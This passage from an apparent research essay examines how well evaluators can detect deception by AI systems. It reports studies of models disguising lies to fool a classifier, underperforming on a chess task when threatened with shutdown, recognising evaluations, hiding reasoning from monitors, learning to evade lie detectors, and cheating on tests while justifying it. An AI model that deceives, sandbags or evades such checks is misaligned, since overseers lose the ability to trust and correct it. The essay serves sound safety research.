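In an experiment published in October 2026, a language model was much better than people at making lies pass as truth, although it seemed to know less about how lies differ from truths. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, gave people and Meta's Llama 3.3 written accounts of personal experiences, some real and some invented, and asked them to reword each account so that a lie-detection program would change its verdict. The people and the model had up to ten attempts and saw the program's verdict and confidence after each one.

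| Goal | People's success rate | Llama 3.3's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People changed their wording to suit the goal. They added features typical of truthful accounts when disguising a lie and removed them when disguising a truth. Llama made much the same changes whatever the goal, and those changes happened to make almost anything look true to the program. Even when the researchers asked it to paraphrase the lies without mentioning deception, a single attempt changed the program's verdict on 35.4% of them, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when they asked it to make the lies seem true.

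Llama tried to disguise the lies and succeeded, but much of its success came from a tendency to write in a way the program classified as truthful. Such a tendency is enough for a liar who only wants to be believed, because that liar doesn't need to make true stories look false.

The comparison probably exaggerates Llama's advantage. The researchers chose it because it was the best of three models, but took whichever people signed up. They also excluded the 70 human rewrites that strayed furthest from the original story, which may have removed some successful cheating. In addition, they used only accounts that the program had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, and its confidence in some of them might have fallen after any rewording.

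More importantly, the judge was a program with little or no general intelligence, although it was right about 78% of the time on the original accounts, which is much better than people usually do. Both Llama and the people were more intelligent than the program, so the experiment can't test the necessity claim. It does count against a simple version of the advantage claim, because Llama 3.3 fooled the program much more often than the people did, even though most of them could probably out-reason Llama on many everyday problems.

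No one knows whether the same rewrites would fool people. People read them only to check that they still matched a summary of the story. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares lies by people and language models in *Mafia*, but it again uses a model, GPT-4-Turbo, to identify the liars from transcripts. A program that looks for patterns in wording may miss a story that any reader would find absurd, or flag one that would convince most people.

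*RogueAI* proposes a more direct test. A person with no special training questions two language models, one of which has been told to deceive within a set scenario, and has a limited number of turns to identify the deceptive one. Both are obviously machines, so seeming human doesn't help. Researchers could run this test with weak and strong models and measure the judges' abilities to see how often people lose to a model less capable than themselves, and whether more capable people lose less often.

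## Does the evidence about people carry over to people evaluating AI?

The 54% average describes people who watch a stranger once, usually for under a minute, and can't check anything the stranger says. People who evaluate an AI system have far more options, so the figure doesn't predict how often they would catch it lying. But an AI system has some advantages over a human suspect. For example, it may be able to tell a test from ordinary use.

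### Questioning many copies

A police interviewer who holds back evidence gets one chance, because a suspect who has heard the evidence can't forget it. An evaluator can restart an AI system from the same point as often as they like. They can reveal the evidence early to one copy and late to another, or ask a question in many ways, and no copy's context includes what the others were told.

Evaluators can also question an AI twice from the same starting point with different incentives, which nobody can do with a human suspect. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used this method to collect examples of models lying. The researchers asked a model a question in a neutral setting, asked it again under pressure, and looked for a contradiction. In one example, a model had to say which of two chess moves leads to checkmate. It chose the right move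 after reading that it was a strong player. After reading that a rating above 1,200 would lead to its permanent shutdown, it chose the wrong move, and it repeated that choice when the researchers asked it to reconsider.

Comparisons like this may also show what kind of deception is happening. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, or it may be exploiting what its owner believes. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it is more likely acting from habit. Evaluators can run the equivalent experiment on a language model by changing what it reads about its audience.

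Repeated questioning works best against a system that makes things up as it goes, because different copies will probably invent different results. It works less well against a false answer that training has reinforced, because every copy may give the same one. Police question suspects separately because people who haven't agreed on a story rarely invent the same one, but two copies of a model might invent the same story without agreeing on it.

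Checking the work itself avoids this problem and gives evaluators of AI their clearest advantage. Outside facts helped people catch liars more than anything else, but the people in those studies often had to wait for the facts to turn up. A company that runs an AI system on its own computers can record every command the system gives and rerun its code, as if the regulator in the Madoff case had owned the depository. Someone still has to read the records, and the regulator's staff did not read the ones they could have obtained.

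### No face, no nerves and plenty of detail

An AI system has no natural demeanour, but this is only a small disadvantage for evaluators, because people learn little from a speaker's face about whether the speaker is lying. *Lie detection and language models*, by philosophybear, describes a set of short videos used to test this. Observers could see and hear the speakers, but judged correctly only 51.8% of the time.

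Losing the verbal cues matters more. Human liars tend to give fewer details, probably because details are hard to invent and easy to check. A language model can invent details in seconds, as Wen and colleagues' story model did with its statistics. It can also write false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones, so readers who trust fluent, confident writing will trust the false statements too.

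Evaluators can ask a model whether it lied, and large models often admit it. Hopkins and colleagues got better results by showing a model its own conversation and asking whether the AI in it had lied. They suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when questioned directly. An interviewer cannot get a human suspect to judge their own testimony as if it were a stranger's.

Confessions from AI can be unreliable, however. None of the players in the trivia game confessed falsely to the expert interrogators. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 UK AI Security Institute study by Cooney, Africa and Irving, put yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model that nobody had trained to hide anything. On 17–27% of the questions, depending on the set, its answers indicated hidden goals, training in concealment or a habit of gaming evaluations. An evaluator who took these answers at face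 value would have wrongly judged a harmless model to be deceptive.

An AI system may also know more about the task than its evaluators do. Full records reduce this advantage, since evaluators can see which experiments the system ran and which it left out of the write-up. The records help less if the system understands the subject better than the evaluators do, because an evaluator can read every line of an analysis without noticing that it uses the wrong method.

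### Recognising a test

An AI system that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts, just as a restaurant that recognises the health inspector can clean its kitchen for the visit. No amount of testing would then show how the system behaves in ordinary use.

Until recently, evaluators could detect a model's belief that it was being evaluated mainly when its output mentioned it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for this belief in the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a question and writing an answer. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the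 description must carry much of the information in the activation. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it.

According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the method showed a Claude model registering its situation as an evaluation on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations. So the model missed most of these tests but rarely mistook ordinary use for a test.

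Evaluators could still learn from a large set of tests if a system recognised 26% of them. Suppose the system misbehaves in 10% of cases, but never when it recognises a test. Evaluators would measure a rate of 7.4%, which is too low but still alarming. If it recognised 99% of tests, they would measure 0.1% and might well release the system. The recognition rate on tests of dangerous behaviour therefore matters most, and it could be higher than on routine programming problems because such tests often need an unusual story. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

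Realistic tests should help. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest of 2026 research, reports that replaying real conversations and simulating actual use measure misbehaviour more accurately. It also reports that training models on descriptions of how evaluations work can make them score as safer and evade monitors. Publishing test methods may therefore help later models pass the tests, much as Bredius's published opinions helped van Meegeren.

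Reading what models write is also becoming less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators check this text for signs of misconduct. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. It adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

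### What repeated judgements add

Evaluators can question an AI system as often as they like, so many weak judgements might add up to a strong one, but not if a single "lie" verdict is enough to reject the system. Suppose evaluators run ten independent checks, each only as good as Bond and DePaulo's judges, who said "lie" after 47% of lies and 39% of truths. A lying system would have a 0.53<sup>10</sup> chance of passing all ten, or about 0.2%, and an honest system would have a 0.61<sup>10</sup> chance, or about 0.7%. Evaluators would reject honest systems about 99% of the time, so they would learn almost nothing from a rejection.

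Evaluators would do better to count the alarms. If they ran ten checks and rejected any system that set off five or more alarms, they would catch about 55% of liars and wrongly reject about 34% of honest systems. With 100 checks and a threshold of 43 alarms, they would catch about 82% and wrongly reject about 24%. To choose that threshold, they need to know that honest systems set off about 39 alarms in 100 checks. Someone who didn't know this might take 39 alarms as overwhelming proof that a system was lying, or wait for a majority and let most liars through.

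Ratings contain more information than yes-or-no verdicts. If each check gives a rating of how dishonest an answer seems, averaging the ratings reduces the random variation but not the gap between lies and truths. Averaging *n* independent ratings divides that variation by √*n*, so 100 ratings raise d-prime from 0.20 to 0.20 × √100, or 2.0. That is close to the 2.1 that the police trainees achieved after learning to hold back evidence.

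This calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, and human judges don't. If a liar has an honest face, one judge after another will trust it. When any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes:

d-prime of the average = 0.20 × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*))

Bond and DePaulo's estimate of how much senders differ in credibility implies that *r* is about 0.08. This seems small, but it removes most of the benefit of having many judges. If evaluators set their threshold so that they wrongly flag 10% of truths, they would catch these shares of lies:

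| Number of judgements | Lies caught if errors are independent | Lies caught if errors have a correlation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 21% |
| 100 | 76% | 27% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 28% |

Even a million judges would not exceed about 28%, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share. Judgements of a single AI system may overlap more than this, since one model writes all the answers in the same persuasive style. If copies of one model also act as the judges, they may all miss the same things.

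Evaluators of AI have two ways around this that people judging recordings of humans usually lack. They can combine different kinds of checks, such as rerunning the code, questioning another copy and reading activations, which are less likely to fail together. They can also compare a system's doubtful answers with answers from the same system that they know to be honest. Both sets of answers share the system's persuasive manner, so its effect largely cancels out. However, it is hard to find answers that are known to be honest and others that are known to be lies.

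### How well lie detectors for AI work

A lie detector for AI is a program that scores how likely a model's answer is to be a lie. Some detectors use only the conversation, while *probes* use the model's activations. Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random lie higher than a random truth. Guessing gives 0.5, and Bond and DePaulo's judges would get about 0.56.

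Hopkins and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They then trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to recognise their own lies. For the kinds of lie covered in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. For other kinds, it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the models without special training.

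The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like, much as the programs learned to recognise paid hotel reviewers rather than lies. Practice on cases in which a model falsely denied one ability helped them catch a model playing chess badly on purpose, but it didn't help them catch false statements of fact. Liars' Bench, a collection of model transcripts released in 2025, had already shown the same weakness.

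*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a test of this kind that uses transcripts from Liars' Bench. Researchers train a probe on models instructed to deceive, then test it on other kinds of lie. In one, a user states a harmful purpose and the model pretends not to know the answer. Many people would approve of that lie, so even a perfect lie detector would not separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

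Larger models generally detected lies better, although the trend wasn't smooth. In Hopkins and colleagues' experiments, the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98–0.99 without special training. This partly supports the advantage claim as it applies to judges. But the conversations often included the threat or instruction that produced the lie, so the judge could see the motive. People also detect lies much better when they know the incentives.

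Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models, with between 2 billion and about a trillion parameters. When they told the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. This may be weaker evidence against the advantage claim than it seems, because some of the detectors read the liar's own activations, where a more capable model may represent the truth more clearly. The detector's information then improves with the liar's ability, which doesn't happen when a person judges a cleverer person.

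Detectors did much worse when models had been trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as the fact that they had worked out a user's gender and were using it in their answers. The three detectors that didn't read the models' written reasoning had been right 81–85% of the time on an even mix of truths and instructed lies, but they were right only 50–65% of the time on the models trained to lie. A fourth detector, which read the reasoning, was still right 82% of the time, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the secret, which gave that detector a large advantage.

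The best detector of one common type reached 84% accuracy on a leading model. Where lies are rare, most of its alarms would still be false, but evaluators could use them to decide where to look first.

### A weak judge and a stronger suspect

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector for AI. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes how a leading team used a judge with 9 billion parameters to catch lies by models with 27 to 120 billion.

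In their method, the judge first answered the question from its own knowledge, without seeing the suspect's final reply. It then rewrote that reply as a plain list of claims, without the tone or hedging. Finally, it judged twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the two options in a different order each time, in case it favoured whichever came first. Rewriting the reply should help with the shared errors described above, because it removes the persuasive manner before the judge assesses the content.

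The method had an average AUROC of 0.926 and was right about 83% of the time on an even mix. One of the two question sets was so easy that a much simpler judge scored 0.96 on it. On the other set, the simpler judge was close to chance, while the method scored between 0.86 and 0.92.

So a judge can catch a more capable liar, at least when the lies concern facts it knows. But the suspects weren't adapting to this judge, and it was told to count any confident false claim as deceptive, so it would also have flagged honest mistakes. EleutherAI's researchers doubt that a weaker judge would do as well when a lie depends on how someone weighs evidence. They also point out that an AI agent on a long task can mislead people by leaving something out, without making any false claim that a judge could check. Their probes were less dependable than the judge, and all five they tested did worse than chance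 on at least one unfamiliar set of lies.

### The shortage of known lies

Psychologists usually know which senders lied, because they told those senders to lie or recorded what really happened. Without that knowledge, they could not have calculated the 54% average. Smith and colleagues argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack equally trustworthy examples for AI, especially of a system planning to mislead someone.

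A model told to lie may be playing a role, and a model that contradicts itself may have changed its beliefs, so neither case proves that the model lied. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check their labels against more complete information, about a quarter of the labels changed.

One of Smith and colleagues' examples is a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides on them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, so it learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. This is deception in the broad sense, because the summaries mislead a monitor and training reinforced them for that reason. But the model may have planned to hide its bias, or it may only have learned a habit of harsher wording. A detector that looks for a plan to mislead should raise an alarm only in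 the first case, and researchers don't know which case this is.

Training a model to lie creates a similar problem, because a model that learns to say the sky is green may have come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and for most of them found little evidence that the models believed something other than what they said. To prove that a model holds such a belief, researchers must already have some way to detect its lies. Their test sets therefore leave out the lies that nobody can yet detect, just as the history of fraud leaves out forgeries that nobody has discovered.

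### Training against a detector

Developers might use a lie detector to train a model to be honest, but the model could learn to evade the detector instead. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with simulated raters who preferred lies unless a detector exposed them. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point, and a detected lie −1.

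If the detector caught lies at random, lying would benefit the model only when the detector caught fewer than a third of them. But under a training method that let the model try out many answers, most of its answers became deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. This is probably because the model found the particular lies that the detector missed. With a more accurate detector, or strict limits on how far the model could move from an honest starting point, the same method produced honest models. Another method, which trained the model only on a fixed set of answers, led to much less lying.

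A detector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do once a model has trained against it, and the same is true of a person's. Bond and DePaulo's senders didn't get thousands of attempts with a score after each one, and they would presumably have succeeded more often if they had.

*The Deception Problem* (2026) reports a later experiment by FAR.AI, where Cundy and Gleave did their earlier work. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests also came to treat the cheating as honest, and some learned to justify it convincingly. A detector that looks for a gap between what a model believes and what it says would then have less to detect. Heavy penalties for detected lies, together with limits on how far the models could change, again kept the models honest.

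Anthropic uses tools that translate activations into text to help monitor its own models. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still give evaluators evidence that nobody has about a human liar, and a model that hides something in its answers may not hide it in its activations.

### Short and long evaluations

Leike's 2022 plan to hand alignment research to AI depends on people being able to recognise good research. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter objected that selecting research because reviewers like it also selects research that fools them. The commenter argued that every additional requirement rules out most of the possible documents, so only a tiny fraction of the ten-page proposals that would look good to a reviewer would also be good.

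In another comment's invented example, perhaps 2<sup>200</sup> texts of a certain length would look like promising proposals, and 2<sup>100</sup> of them would be correct. A system that chose at random from the promising ones would almost never choose a correct one. According to a guess in a later comment, only 2<sup>150</sup> might still look convincing after Paul Christiano had studied them for five years. Even then, there would be about a million billion wrong proposals for every correct one.

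The main reply apparently came from Christiano, since another participant contrasts the critic's approach with that of ARC, the research centre Christiano founded. He agreed that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. In a long evaluation, with equally well-informed critics pointing out flaws, he thought it "rapidly becomes easier to just do good work", though this depends on the kind of work. He also noted that the counting argument applies equally to a human researcher, however clever. If it held, almost everything a person wrote to look like good alignment research would be persuasive but wrong, which he thought was only partly true.

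The critic answered that human researchers can examine how they reached an idea and can often show others. An AI system may think so differently from people that faking a line of reasoning they can follow would be easier for it than using one. This is an argument for also evaluating the process behind the research, as Carlsmith later discussed.

In his reply, Leike doubted that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, but he was fairly optimistic that people with AI assistance could evaluate proposals more easily than they could produce them. He also thought it mattered much more to avoid accepting bad proposals than to recognise every good one, because an AI system can always produce more proposals.

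Lie-detection research gives little support to the counting argument by itself. Someone describing last Saturday could tell countless believable false stories and only one true one. But most speakers don't choose at random from everything believable, so if 5% of statements are lies, about 96% of the statements that Bond and DePaulo's judges believed would be true. As Christiano argued, how the author arrives at a proposal matters more than how many bad proposals exist. This offers little reassurance if training has selected an AI system's answers for being believable, because the system then no longer resembles the mostly honest speakers who make trust a good policy.

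The evidence about people fits Christiano's view of short evaluations well, because Bond and DePaulo's judges and Wen and colleagues' readers all had very little time.

His view of long evaluations is harder to assess. Madoff's fraud and the false Vermeer both lasted for years despite well-informed critics, because the people in charge ignored the critics or never heard them. Time and criticism help only if someone with authority listens to the critics and checks what they say.

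Strict evaluation can lead to good work only if good work is possible. The teenagers in Project Alpha could not bend spoons with their minds, so the correct outcome of strict controls was no result. If an AI system can't solve a problem, a long evaluation may stop it from faking a solution, but the evaluators must then be willing to accept that they don't have one.

Critics also need something they can check. A long evaluation of a mathematical proof can end with a computer-checked version, but in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, honest debaters often could not find the mistake in an argument they knew was wrong. In the discussion of Leike's plan, Christiano placed alignment research somewhere between these two cases. His critic thought it was closer to the hard-to-check end, because mathematics and physics have precise definitions of what they study and alignment research mostly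 doesn't yet.

Nobody in the exchange said how long a long evaluation has to be. If experts need a week to criticize and judge one proposal, and AI agents write hundreds of proposals in that week, most proposals will get only a short evaluation, and even Christiano expects people to be easier to fool in short evaluations.
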